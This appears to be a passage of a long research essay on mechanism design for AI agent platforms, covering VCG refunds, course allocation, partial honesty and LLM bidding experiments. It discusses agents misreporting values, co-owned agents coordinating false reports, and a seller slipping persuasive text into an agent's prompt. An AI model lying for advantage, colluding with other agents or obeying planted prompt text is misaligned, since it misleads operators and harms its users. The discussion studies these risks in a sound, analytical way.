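Suppose three agents bid 4, 3 and 2 for a reserved slot on the database, and there is no seller. VCG gives the slot to the highest bidder, which pays 3, the slot's value to the agent that would otherwise have won it. The operator can then refund each agent one third of the lower of the other two bids. The first two agents get 2/3 each and the third gets 1. These refunds return 2⅓ of the 3 collected, so the group loses only 22% of the payment. No agent can raise its own refund by changing its bid.

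The result depends on the bids. If the lowest bid had been 0, this formula would have returned only 1 of the 3. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the formula with the best guarantee whatever the bids turn out to be. They solved the problem for identical units, assuming that no agent values an extra unit more than the one before it. For a single unit, Guo (2009), in a lecture with the same title, gives the largest share of the payment that could be lost:

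| Bidders | Simple formula | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 13% | 0.085% |

For any fixed number of units, the share returned in the worst case approaches 100% as the number of bidders grows. With many bidders, removing one hardly changes the price, so the operator can estimate the revenue accurately without using that bidder's report. Hervé Moulin independently reached the same formula for agents that want one unit each, although he measured the lost money against the value created instead of the payments collected.

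This is a strong reply to the complaint about money burning, at least for a busy platform that sells identical slots. But five bidders can still lose more than a quarter of the payment. The guarantee also disappears if an agent may value a second unit more than the first, for example because its job needs two processors and can't run on one. Guo and Conitzer show that no refund formula can then improve on plain VCG in the worst case.

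Decisions about shared projects are also harder. If one agent values the tool at 90 and the other two value it at nothing, VCG buys it and charges the first agent 60, two thirds of the tool's total value. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues report in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* that the loss in such cases can reach (n − 1)/n of the total value, a share that rises with the number of agents. A refund based on the smallest total tax the group could have paid, given the other agents' reports, returns nothing, because each agent could have made every tax zero by changing its own report.

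For three agents, Naroditskiy and colleagues found a formula that guarantees two thirds of the value honest agents would get, compared with one third under VCG. Their measure counts the money agents keep when they don't buy, so a group can score well even when buying leaves it worse off. In the original tool example, the group ends up with 85 of a possible 100 under VCG, but it would have kept 90 by buying nothing.

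In *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) show that when members split a project's cost equally, no efficient, strategyproof and deficit-free rule leaves the group at least as well off as VCG in every case and better off in some. Any formula that improves on VCG in the worst case must therefore leave the group with less than VCG would in some other case.

Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, proved that large groups can recover nearly everything, settling a question open since 2012. The best previous guarantee without special assumptions about the agents' values approached only one half. Guo's formula estimates how far the reported total falls short of the project's cost, then the error in that estimate, then the error in the correction, and so on.

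However, the new bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log n, so going from a thousand agents to a billion reduces it by only about a third. Better formulas may exist for groups of ordinary size, but researchers have found the optimal ones only for up to five agents.

### When agents cannot pay: the Harvard course draft

Many operators can't charge for access, or don't want the richest users to get everything. Harvard Business School faces this problem when it assigns elective courses. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied how the school divided about 9,000 seats among some 900 second-year students.

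Each student submits a ranked list of courses, and a computer picks one course for each student in each of ten rounds. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses in each later round. A student whose favourite course rarely fills up can gain by lying and ranking a popular course first, because the favourite will still be available in the next round. When many students do this, popular courses fill up sooner, and some seats go to students who want them less than those who missed out.

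The obvious strategyproof alternative is random serial dictatorship. The computer draws a random order, and the first student gets all ten of her preferred courses before the second student gets any. A student can't affect her place in the order and gets her favorite courses among those left when her turn comes, so she has no reason to lie. The procedure also leaves no swaps that would benefit everyone involved, whereas in the 2010 analysis of the draft, such swaps were possible for about 15% of the seats, or 6% under the strictest test.

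To compare the procedures, Budish and Cantillon needed to know what students really wanted. They took each student's true top five from a survey that the school ran before the draft and filled in the rest from the list the student later submitted. This probably understates how much students lied. They then simulated the draft with honest lists, the draft with the lists students actually submitted, and the lottery. Budish and Cantillon (2011), in the web appendix to the published version, give the revised results:

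| Procedure | Students who got their favourite course | Average rank of courses received | Students who got all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest lists | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft, submitted lists | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

A lower average rank is better, and 5.5 is the best possible. Lying reduced the share of students who got their favourite course by 19 percentage points. The procedure that removed every reason to lie reduced it by another 14 points. The results ranked in the same order when the researchers changed their assumptions about which lists were honest, and in a simulated school with 1,000 students.

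Budish and Cantillon attribute the lottery's poor results to what they call "callousness". A lucky student takes her tenth choice even if it is another student's first. She gains little, while the other student may lose a great deal.

Suppose two students with random tastes each take two of four single-seat courses. Under the lottery, the first student picks both of her courses before the second picks any, so the second gets his favourite only half the time and the average chance of getting one's favourite is 75%. Under the draft, the first picks one course, the second picks two and the first takes what is left, which raises the average to 87.5%. In a large group where each student takes ten courses, again with random tastes, single seats and honest reports, the average would be about 95% under the draft and 50% under the lottery.

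The lottery's disadvantage doesn't depend on students disliking risk. Students who care only about getting all ten favourites would prefer the lottery, but those who care mainly about their favourite course, or about the average rank of their courses, would usually do better in the draft. Holding separate lotteries for different goods can waste still more. *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation (2025)* points out that a student who cares mostly about courses may draw a late place for courses and an early one for housing, while another student has the opposite problem.

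Budish and Cantillon (2012) also design a draft that reduces the harm lying does. In this "proxy draft", students report their true preferences, and the computer draws the order and then works out the most advantageous list for each student. In a large group, no student can then do better by lying, because the computer already manipulates the draft for everyone. In simulations, the results fell between those of the honest draft and the actual one.

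The study gives operators a reason not to let strategyproofness override every other goal, but it doesn't justify ignoring manipulation. Harvard's students made some mistakes even though the procedure was fairly simple. AI agents might find more profitable lies, which could make the draft perform worse. An operator would have to test this with the agents it expects to admit.

### Monitoring, computation and delay

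Strategyproof rules keep an agent from gaining by lying alone, but agents can still gain by lying together. Suppose A and B each report that they would gain 100 from the shared tool. Either report is enough to outweigh C's loss of 25, so neither agent changes the decision alone and neither pays tax. If C stood to lose 50, the same reports would lead the group to buy a tool that left it 15 worse off. A company that owned both A and B could coordinate their reports without arranging a deal. The operator therefore has to find out who controls which accounts and watch for coordinated reports.

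The operator also has to check that agents do what they promised, since an agent that bids truthfully for a job may still do it badly. If the operator audits less and raises the penalty to compensate, an honest agent loses more whenever an audit wrongly finds it at fault.

The tool example takes little computation. The operator solves the problem once with all three agents and once without each of them, which takes four additions. The computation gets much harder when agents want combinations of items. With 20 different items there are more than a million possible bundles, and an agent may value each one differently. The operator must find the best way to divide the items, then repeat the search with each agent left out. Approximate answers are often good enough in practice, but VCG's guarantee of honesty relies on finding the best outcome, and an agent may be able to exploit the errors in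 an approximate answer.

Even for the proxy draft, Budish and Cantillon had to find a list for each student that was best given when each course would fill up, although those times depended on the lists. Their program repeatedly adjusted both, sometimes shifting the times at random when it got stuck. It always found an answer in the Harvard data, usually within a few tries.

Participants also have to report their preferences. Budish and Kessler (2015), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, describe the assumption that people can do this perfectly as common and potentially unrealistic. They tested it with real participants before the Wharton business school changed its course allocation. A language-model agent could fill in a long form without getting tired, but it can report what its user wants only if the user has told it or it has guessed correctly.

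Making lying unprofitable takes time. VCG can't make a decision until every report is in, so one slow agent holds up the rest. Bargaining over a single trade can produce a sale that a one-off procedure would have missed, because an agent that is keen to trade loses more by waiting, but the agents then lose time instead of money. An auction may be well worth running for a week of reserved database capacity, but for a query that takes a fraction of a second, collecting the bids could easily take longer than waiting in the queue.

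## What partly honest agents allow a designer to do

VCG makes honesty one of an agent's best choices, but often not the only one. A and B, whose true gains from the shared tool were 20 and 15, could therefore both report 100 and force the purchase on C, which stood to lose 50. Neither would gain by switching to an honest report alone.

Suppose, however, that A mildly prefers honesty and tells the truth whenever lying would not get it a better outcome. While B reports 100, A gets the tool without paying tax whether it reports 20 or 100, so it reports 20. The purchase now depends on B, which would have to pay a tax of 30 for a gain of 15. B does better by telling the truth too, so the arrangement ends without an audit or a penalty, and the group correctly buys nothing.

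Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call such an agent "partially honest". This honesty is very weak, because the agent will lie for even the smallest improvement in the outcome. If one company owned both A and B, A's lie would save the company B's tax of 30, so A would keep lying. A partially honest agent needn't be prosocial, since it can have λ = 0 and use honesty only to break ties.

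### Why bad equilibria are hard to remove

Dutta and Sen study a designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences, although the agents know one another's. The designer has a rule that specifies which outcomes are right for each set of preferences, and needs a game whose equilibria produce exactly those outcomes. Economists call this Nash implementation. Every equilibrium has to produce a right outcome, because the agents might settle on any of them.

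Suppose A, B and C must adopt one of three tools. The operator wants the tool that most agents rank first, with ties broken alphabetically. The agents' preferences could be either of these:

| | A | B | C | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X | X |
| **Case 2** | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | Y, Z, X | Y |

Only C's preferences differ, and C ranks X last in both cases. If a game has an equilibrium that leads to X in case 1, C must be unable to get Y or Z by changing its message, because it prefers both to X. That is still true in case 2, and nothing has changed for A and B, so the same messages are still an equilibrium. They still lead to X, although the right choice is now Y. No game can therefore implement this rule if the agents are purely self-interested.

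The economist Eric Maskin showed that a rule must satisfy a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, to avoid this problem. If the rule selects an outcome in one case but not in another, some agent must prefer an alternative to that outcome in the second case that it didn't prefer in the first. If agents can have any preferences, a rule that always selects a single outcome satisfies this condition only if it selects the same outcome every time.

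Maskin also proved that with three or more agents, monotonicity is enough if the rule has a second property, No Veto Power. A rule has this property if it accepts any outcome that all agents but one rank first. The operator's rule does, because it always selects a tool that two of the three agents rank first.

### How one honest agent helps

Dutta and Sen prove that if there are at least three agents and at least one is partially honest, a designer can implement every rule that satisfies No Veto Power. Monotonicity is no longer necessary. The designer has to know that an honest agent is present, but not which one it is. Their game works as follows:

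1. Each agent reports everyone's preferences, names an outcome and picks a whole number.
2. If all the agents, or all but one, report the same preferences and name the same outcome, and that outcome is right for those preferences, the group adopts it.
3. Otherwise, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it named.

Suppose case 2 is true but all three agents report case 1 and name X. No agent can change the outcome alone, since the other two still agree, so purely self-interested agents could keep making the false report. A partially honest agent would switch to reporting case 2, because it can tell the truth without changing the outcome. The false consensus is therefore not an equilibrium. If all three agents agree on the true case, they have no reason to switch, because none can change the outcome alone and all are already telling the truth, so that consensus is an equilibrium.

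If the agents' reports don't all match, at least two of the three can trigger the number contest and win it with a high enough number. They will choose not to only if they already have their favourite outcome. Under No Veto Power, that outcome is one the designer wanted.

Dutta and Sen show that the result also holds when no agent is certain to be honest, as long as one particular agent has some probability above zero, however small, of being partially honest. If every agent is partially honest, the designer can drop the number contest in settings such as markets where each agent cares only about the goods it receives. Telling the truth can then be strictly better for each agent than any other report.

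### Where the result stops

The theorem doesn't cover agents that profit from lying. In the Harvard course draft, a student could get a better schedule by falsely ranking a popular course first, and a partially honest student would do so. The theorem also doesn't overturn the impossibility results for strategyproof rules, which concern agents with private information. Dutta and Sen assume that agents know one another's preferences, which is plausible for a few long-standing partners but not for strangers on an open platform.

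Even among well-informed agents, the number contest has no natural end, because an agent can always name a higher number. The definition of partial honesty also assumes that the other agents' reports stay fixed. If A is the honest agent in the example, switching to the truth leaves X in place at first, but B could then join A and get Y adopted. A prefers X, so it might keep lying if it looked one step ahead.

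With only two agents, a designer who receives conflicting reports can't tell which one is lying. Partial honesty still helps, but less than it does with three or more agents. Dutta and Sen show that if the number of options is even and agents can rank them in any strict order, no rule that treats both agents alike and all options alike can be implemented, even if both agents are partially honest.

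The result also depends on what an agent feels obliged to be honest about. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, consider agents that care about being truthful only on certain matters, such as the preferences of certain members of the group. Suppose A is the only honest agent in the example and cares only about describing its own preferences correctly. Those are the same in both cases, so A can report case 1 when case 2 is true without violating its standard of honesty, and the bad equilibrium remains. Lombardi and Yoshihara show that Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again when agents' preferences vary independently and their standards of honesty don't overlap enough. Training a model never to misstate its own user's wishes would therefore be useful, but might not make it honest about the matters required for the theorem to hold.

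### How truthfully language models bid

Auctions make it easy to test truthful reporting because the experimenter assigns each bidder's value and can compare it with the bid. In a second-price auction, the simplest case of VCG, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's value is always a best choice. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders should bid less than their values. With three bidders and values drawn evenly from a range starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the bidder's value.

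*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) ran five models through seven auction settings. Each auction had three bidders, all running on the same model and told to maximise expected profit. It compared the models' bids with human results reconstructed from the summary statistics of published experiments. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In the last two rows, the bidders' values had a shared component.

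| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed bids | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, sealed bids | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, sealed bids, shared component | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Ascending clock, shared component | 3.5% | 0.8% | no bids | too few bids |

GPT-4o found roughly the same auctions difficult as people did. Its order of difficulty matched the human order for eight of the ten possible pairs of the five private-value settings. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also mostly followed the human order. The small Llama model reversed it, and GPT-5-mini made so few errors that its order means little. The models' errors were often different from people's. People in second-price auctions tend to bid above their value, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's errors in the ordinary version of that auction were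 bids below its value.

In the ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last one left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so a bidder's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches what the item is worth to it. This is easier to see than with a sealed bid, because leaving early gives a bidder nothing and staying can't lose it money while the price is below that value. The bidder doesn't have to work out what others might bid. Economists call a mechanism with this property obviously strategy-proof.

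In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models bid closer to their values in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid auction. Values ranged from $0 to $49. The average shortfall of bids below values was $0.50 with sealed bids and $0.10 with the clock for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 and $1.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 and $0.50 for GPT-4o, and $5.30 and $0.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

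Better explanations also reduced bidding errors without any change to the auction. Explaining in the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average error in sealed bids across the four models from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. The best bid doesn't depend on what opponents do, and asking the models to think about that raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

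The same researchers had models rank four schools under a procedure in which students can't gain by lying. The models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, but only 0.2% when the researchers added to the prompt that a rejection only sends a student on to the next choice. In another version, the models answered a series of simple questions, such as whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. Claude made errors in 8.2% of these decisions and Gemma in 1.4%, while the other two models made none. These rates count individual answers, so they aren't comparable with the errors in full rankings.

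### Honesty or a missed opportunity

A model that bids its exact value may be honest, may have worked out that truthful bidding is its best strategy, or may have copied the number in its prompt. One that bids a different amount may not be trying to deceive anyone. Zhu and colleagues asked for a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction but is pointless in a second-price one. GPT-4o stated this plan about as often under both rules, and also in a third-price auction, where the best bid is above one's value, so it seems to have applied a familiar habit regardless of the rules.

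Newer models make such mistakes less often, but the wording can still mislead them. Under the standard description, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of only $0.03. Another description presented the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error then rose from zero to $8.70, largely because many of its plans treated the auction as first-price and correctly derived the best bid for that format. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An operator could therefore change how truthfully agents bid by rewriting its help page, without changing the rules.

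Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, came closer to testing partial honesty. They ran a second-price auction in which the top bidder valued the item at 90 and the next at 65. As the top bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 1 of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Both models won every time, so an operator who checked only whether the item went to the agent that valued it most would have seen no difference.

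As long as the runner-up bid about 65, every bid in that range would have won at the same price. Llama 3.1 8B therefore had nothing to gain by lying, and a partially honest agent would have bid 90. But a model with no preference for lying would produce the same spread if it treated the bid as a rough estimate. Llama 4 Scout's consistent bids of 90 are just as hard to interpret, because 90 was also the textbook answer. The experiment covers only two fairly small models in one simple auction, where neither could profit from lying.

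In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, GPT-5-mini did have to choose between stating its value and making more money, and it bid almost exactly the profit-maximising amount below its value. In their second-price auctions, it bid its value. A capable self-interested bidder would behave this way, and so would a partially honest one. Even the low bids are weak evidence of dishonesty, because a first-price bid is an offer to pay, not a statement of the bidder's value.

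A better test would ask agents for a factual report, such as how urgent a query is. In one condition a false report would change nothing, and in another it would move the query up the queue. The experimenter would also check that the model can identify the profitable lie when asked. An agent that tells the truth in the first condition but lies in the second is partially honest. An agent that recognizes the profitable lie and still tells the truth in the second condition has the stronger honesty that could let an operator do without VCG. Without the check, an experimenter could mistake a model that hasn't noticed the opportunity to lie for an honest one, and a more capable version might notice it and lie.

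### When preferences change with the prompt

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a different Guo from the one who studied VCG refunds, raises a more basic objection. VCG assumes that each agent has a definite value for every outcome, but the same model can reverse its preference between outcomes when the prompt changes. The thesis concludes that some combination of prompts will always give an agent a reason to lie.

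The tool example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose A's net gain from the tool is 20 under a prompt that stresses speed and −5 under one that stresses economy. B and C are as in the original example, where A pays a tax of 10 if the group buys. Under the speed prompt, A ends up with 10 if it reports 20 and 0 if it reports −5. Under the economy prompt, A ends up with 0 if it reports −5 and −15 if it reports 20, because it loses 5 from the tool and also pays the tax. Under either prompt, A does best by reporting its actual value under that prompt.

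Guo's proof reaches the opposite conclusion because its payment formula has the reverse sign of the standard VCG tax. Under that formula, A would receive 10 for making the others 10 worse off, so lying can be profitable. With the usual sign, the lie in the proof is never profitable. Guo also notes that the argument assumes agents know their own values under the prompt they actually have, which is all the standard proof of VCG's honesty needs.

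The objection is right that A lacks a stable preference to report. If A's user wants to save money but a careless phrase in the prompt makes the model favour speed, A can report its value truthfully and still buy something its user didn't want. The group's decision will then be efficient only for values that none of the users hold. A seller could cause this deliberately by slipping persuasive text into A's prompt, and no tax on A's report would prevent it.

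A designer can treat the user as the participant and the prompt as part of the user's report. A user with settled preferences who understands VCG has no reason to write a prompt that misrepresents them, because a misleading prompt, like any other false report, would not benefit the user. The remaining task is to make the agent express those preferences reliably. The user can state values as numbers, and the developer can check whether the agent gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

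Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of VCG. The clock experiments support that advice, but mainly because such mechanisms are easier to understand. An agent whose values shift during a clock auction will still leave at the wrong price. Guo's estimates also suggest that reasoning errors are the larger problem. GPT-4 departs from the best play at an estimated rate of 13.8% because of reasoning errors and 1.9% because of preferences that a change of prompt reverses.

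## Where rules cannot reach: incomplete contracts and prosocial agents

An operator can read every bid and vote that agents send, but often it can't see how carefully they work. Suppose agents A and B agree that A will write a software manual and B will translate it. The operator can check that both parts arrived, and their contract can include a fine for delivering nothing. But the operator can't tell whether A tested each instruction or B looked up each technical term, and neither agent can prove afterwards that the other was careless.

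A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible future situation. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* points out that no contract fully does this. It traces research on incomplete contracts to a 1951 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, who modelled employment as such a contract.

Huang and colleagues collect several reasons from the economic literature why contracts are incomplete. Both parties may know a fact that neither can prove to a court. Clauses take effort to write, some situations are too complex to describe, and enforcement can cost more than it is worth. Sometimes the parties leave a term vague on purpose to stay flexible. Wyse and colleagues cite economists who speculate that AI agents will make detailed, custom-made agreements much cheaper to reach, but a more detailed contract still wouldn't let the operator see whether A tested its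 instructions.

### What a contract can and can't fix

Huang and colleagues add hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, which the operator can see, and whether to put in high or low effort, which it can't. The numbers below apply their formulas to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied by six to avoid fractions. With no contract, both agents defect and get 4 each. If a contract forces both to cooperate by delivering their part of the manual, only effort remains to be chosen:

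| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| **A is careless** | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

If B is careful, A gets 16 by being careful and 18 by being careless. A fine can't remove this temptation, because the operator can't tell careful work from careless work and would have to fine both. The best outcome, in which both are careful, is therefore not an equilibrium for self-interested agents.

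The contract still raises the agents' combined payoff well above the 8 they would get without it. If B is careless, A does better by being careful (13 against 12), so in a stable outcome one agent is careful and the other is careless. Their payoffs then add up to 31, compared with a maximum of 32. Agents that can't settle which of them will be careless may do worse. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each is careful a third of the time and their combined payoff averages 28.

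### How much prosociality is enough

Prosocial agents could recover the missing point. The λ model, in which an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times total welfare, comes from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011), which also shows how to calculate the λ that agents need in any game. For each way one agent could gain by changing its own action from the best outcome, the calculation divides the agent's gain by the resulting loss in total welfare. The largest of these ratios is the smallest λ at which the best outcome is an equilibrium.

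In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 and the total falls by 1, which gives the same threshold of 2 as before. The calculation works for other games too:

| Game | Private gain | Loss in total | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden effort, with delivery enforced | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Public goods game, three players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
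| Traveller's dilemma, prices from 2 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In a two-player game, a λ of 2 only requires an agent to care about its partner two thirds as much as about itself. Total welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 3 and its partner's a weight of 2. In the public goods game, the λ needed rises with the size of the group, because each player gets back a smaller share of what it contributes. If the pot still grows by half, the λ needed is 1 with three players and approaches 2 in a very large group.

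For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, Apt and Schäfer find that no finite λ is enough. This happens when agents can vary their use of a resource by tiny amounts. At the best level of use, a tiny increase barely changes the total value but still benefits the agent that makes it. The practical loss may be small. Suppose two agents share a database, and the value of each query falls steadily from 1 to 0 as total use rises from 0 to 1. Self-interested agents get 89% of the greatest possible total value, and agents with λ = 2 get 99%.

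### The theorem

Huang and colleagues' argument is more general than the manual example. In their model, the world can be in any of a finite number of states, some of which the designer's rules can't distinguish. They call a group of indistinguishable states a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains.

Suppose A and B should both run their large jobs tonight if the database is healthy, and both wait if it is close to failure. If nobody can prove which condition it is in, a rule that makes them wait delays the jobs needlessly when the database is healthy, while a rule that makes them run the jobs may crash it when it is close to failure.

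An incontractible cell doesn't cause a loss by itself. If A and B know that the database is about to fail, and a crash would ruin their own jobs, they will wait without being told to. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition, which the paper calls strict incontractibility. A mechanism has this property if, with positive probability, a state arises in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents.

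The cooperation gap of a mechanism M is the average welfare lost even if self-interested agents always settle on their best equilibrium:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

Here ω is the state, W\* is the highest possible total in that state, and W̄ is the total in the best equilibrium under M. The theorem is that if every mechanism available to the designer is strictly incontractible, the gap is above zero for all of them. Huang and colleagues wrote in their May preprint that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss, but changed "realistic" to "common" in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

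### How much the theorem assumes

The conclusion follows almost directly from the property. If no best outcome is an equilibrium in some state, every equilibrium in that state falls short of the best. No equilibrium can exceed the best in any other state, so the average across states must fall short too. It is harder to tell whether real mechanisms have the property, but the paper's appendix gives two conditions under which they do.

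The first condition is that the available evidence looks the same whether an agent cooperates or defects, so any fine or reward is the same too, and the agent still gains privately from defecting. Careless work on the manual is an example. The second condition is that the designer can detect defection but can't impose a penalty larger than the gain. For example, an agent might gain 2 by defecting and then abandon an account worth 1. Both conditions are plausible on an open platform, and economists have studied both problems for decades. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if the designer can make unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome.

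A designer might still hope to shrink the gap as far as it likes by trying better and better mechanisms. The paper rules this out with a lower bound:

Δ(M) ≥ p_min × γ,

where p_min is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best. The bound does follow. Every mechanism fails in at least one state, that state has a probability of at least p_min, and the loss there is at least γ. Neither number depends on the mechanism.

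However, the proof assumes that agents do not randomise. If they did, a series of mechanisms might lead them to the best outcome 90%, 99% and then 99.9% of the time, bringing the loss ever closer to zero. The bound can also be very small, because with a thousand possible states, p_min is at most one in a thousand. The manual example has only one state, and its second-best total is 1 below the best, so the bound is 1. The contract loses exactly this amount in its best equilibrium, about 3% of the maximum.

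The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a broader objection to theories of incomplete contracts in 1999. They argued that parties may not need to describe future events if they can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because they can write the contract in terms of payoffs. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these assumptions. The objection is most persuasive when the agents all know something that the operator doesn't, as in Dutta and Sen's game, where agents report one another's preferences. It is less persuasive for the manual, because B may have no idea how carefully A worked.

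Prosocial agents need information as well. The paper proves that when λ is high enough, the best outcome is an equilibrium in every state, provided the agents know enough to identify it. If neither A nor B knows whether the database is about to fail, they won't know whether to wait, even if they care about each other.

The paper also describes prosociality as individually beneficial, since in a strict dilemma every agent earns more when all cooperate than in any selfish equilibrium. But that result compares prosocial agents with selfish agents that have no contract. In the manual example, a careless agent with a careful partner gets 18 under the contract and would get only 16 if both were careful, so its owner would lose by making it prosocial.

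### When altruism makes congestion worse

Raising λ can stabilize bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose A's data are on server X and B's are on server Y. A job takes one minute for each agent using the server, plus 1.5 minutes if it runs on the other agent's server. Each job takes one minute when both agents use their own servers. Now suppose an outage has made them swap, so each job takes 2.5 minutes, and neither has switched back.

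If A alone returns to X, its time falls to 2 minutes, but B is still at X and B's time rises to 3.5, so the total goes up from 5 to 5.5. A self-interested A returns anyway. B then moves back to Y to avoid the crowding, and the total drops to 2. If A's λ is above 1, it stays where it is, because moving alone would add more to B's time than it would take off A's. If B reasons in the same way, neither moves and the total remains 5.

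Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, report general limits for games of this kind, in which delays rise in proportion to use. They measure altruism by α, which runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that cares only about the total, so that λ = α/(1 − α). In the worst equilibrium, total delay can be as much as

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times the minimum. This rises from 2.5 with selfish agents to 3 with fully altruistic ones. The best equilibrium improves, because its delay is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, which falls from 2 to 1. Altruism therefore makes it possible to do better but doesn't ensure that agents will.

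A message suggesting that A and B switch back together would solve their problem. The structure of the choice also matters. When every agent picks one server from the same list, the worst-case ratio in equilibria where no agent randomises falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism increases.

Mixed populations can also do badly. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) models road traffic with many small users. It finds that the possible harm from altruists is greatest when they make up half of the traffic and disappears as their share approaches zero or 100%. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) looks for conditions under which adding altruists is sure to help. An open platform that admits some prosocial agents might have a harmful mixture of this kind.

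Huang and colleagues respond that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because no action always counts as cooperating. Moving back to X helps if B moves too and does harm if B doesn't. This limits the comparison, but agents on the platform will face both kinds of problem, and a designer can't give them a different λ for each without knowing in advance which kind they will face.

### Testing hidden effort

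To see whether the gap appears in practice, Huang and colleagues had five language models play prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with hidden effort. The same model played both sides. They used thirty scenarios for each game and repeated each scenario five times. In one scenario, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Outsiders can see reports of abuse, but not how much work went into the safeguards.

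In some conditions, the agents could first negotiate an agreement, which couldn't refer to effort. The researchers either told them that nobody would enforce it or had another model turn it into code. The code could fine an agent, transfer points or override its choice to cooperate or defect. The agents were selfish, with a prompt to maximise their own payoff, prosocial, with a prompt to maximise the group's total, or had no instruction about what to maximise. The average scores for the prisoner's dilemma were:

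| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Unenforced agreement** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| **Contract enforced by code** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, prosocial agents scored about 60 points more than selfish ones in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 points more in the stag hunt when some effort was hidden. In ordinary versions of the games, with no hidden effort, the difference was only 16 points, small enough to be due to chance. As the theorem predicts, prosociality added much more when the contract couldn't cover everything that mattered.

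In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) also found that rules can achieve a lot when little is hidden. They built a barter market in which 18 agents had to trade to get the goods they needed, and told each agent that it owed the others nothing. Of the eight sets of rules they tried, the most effective let agents hand a trade to a mediator that could carry out both sides of it. Software can count goods much more easily than it can judge the quality of a manual.

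However, the 60-point difference overstates the difference in welfare. The score appears to be the share of games in which a pair reached the best joint outcome, so a pair with one careful and one careless agent would score zero even if it earned 31 of a possible 32. All the games have the same effort structure as the manual example. In theory, when cooperation is enforced, two purely self-interested agents should never both be careful, or should both be careful one time in nine if they choose at random. The selfish agents' score of 38.9 is therefore higher than the theory predicts.

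Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and 87% as much in the stag hunt. Better contracts could have reduced the gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish agents cooperated only 82% of the time even with enforcement, although the rules allowed them to write a contract that made cooperation compulsory. GPT-4o, which wrote less effective contracts than the other models, scored 0.7 when selfish.

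### Why agents with no measured prosociality kept their agreements

The scores for agents with no instruction are harder to explain, because Huang and colleagues estimated a λ at or near zero for every model except GPT-4o. The highest estimate among the other four models was 0.11, for GPT-5.4, and its margin of error reached only 0.36, far below the λ of 2 needed in the prisoner's dilemma above.

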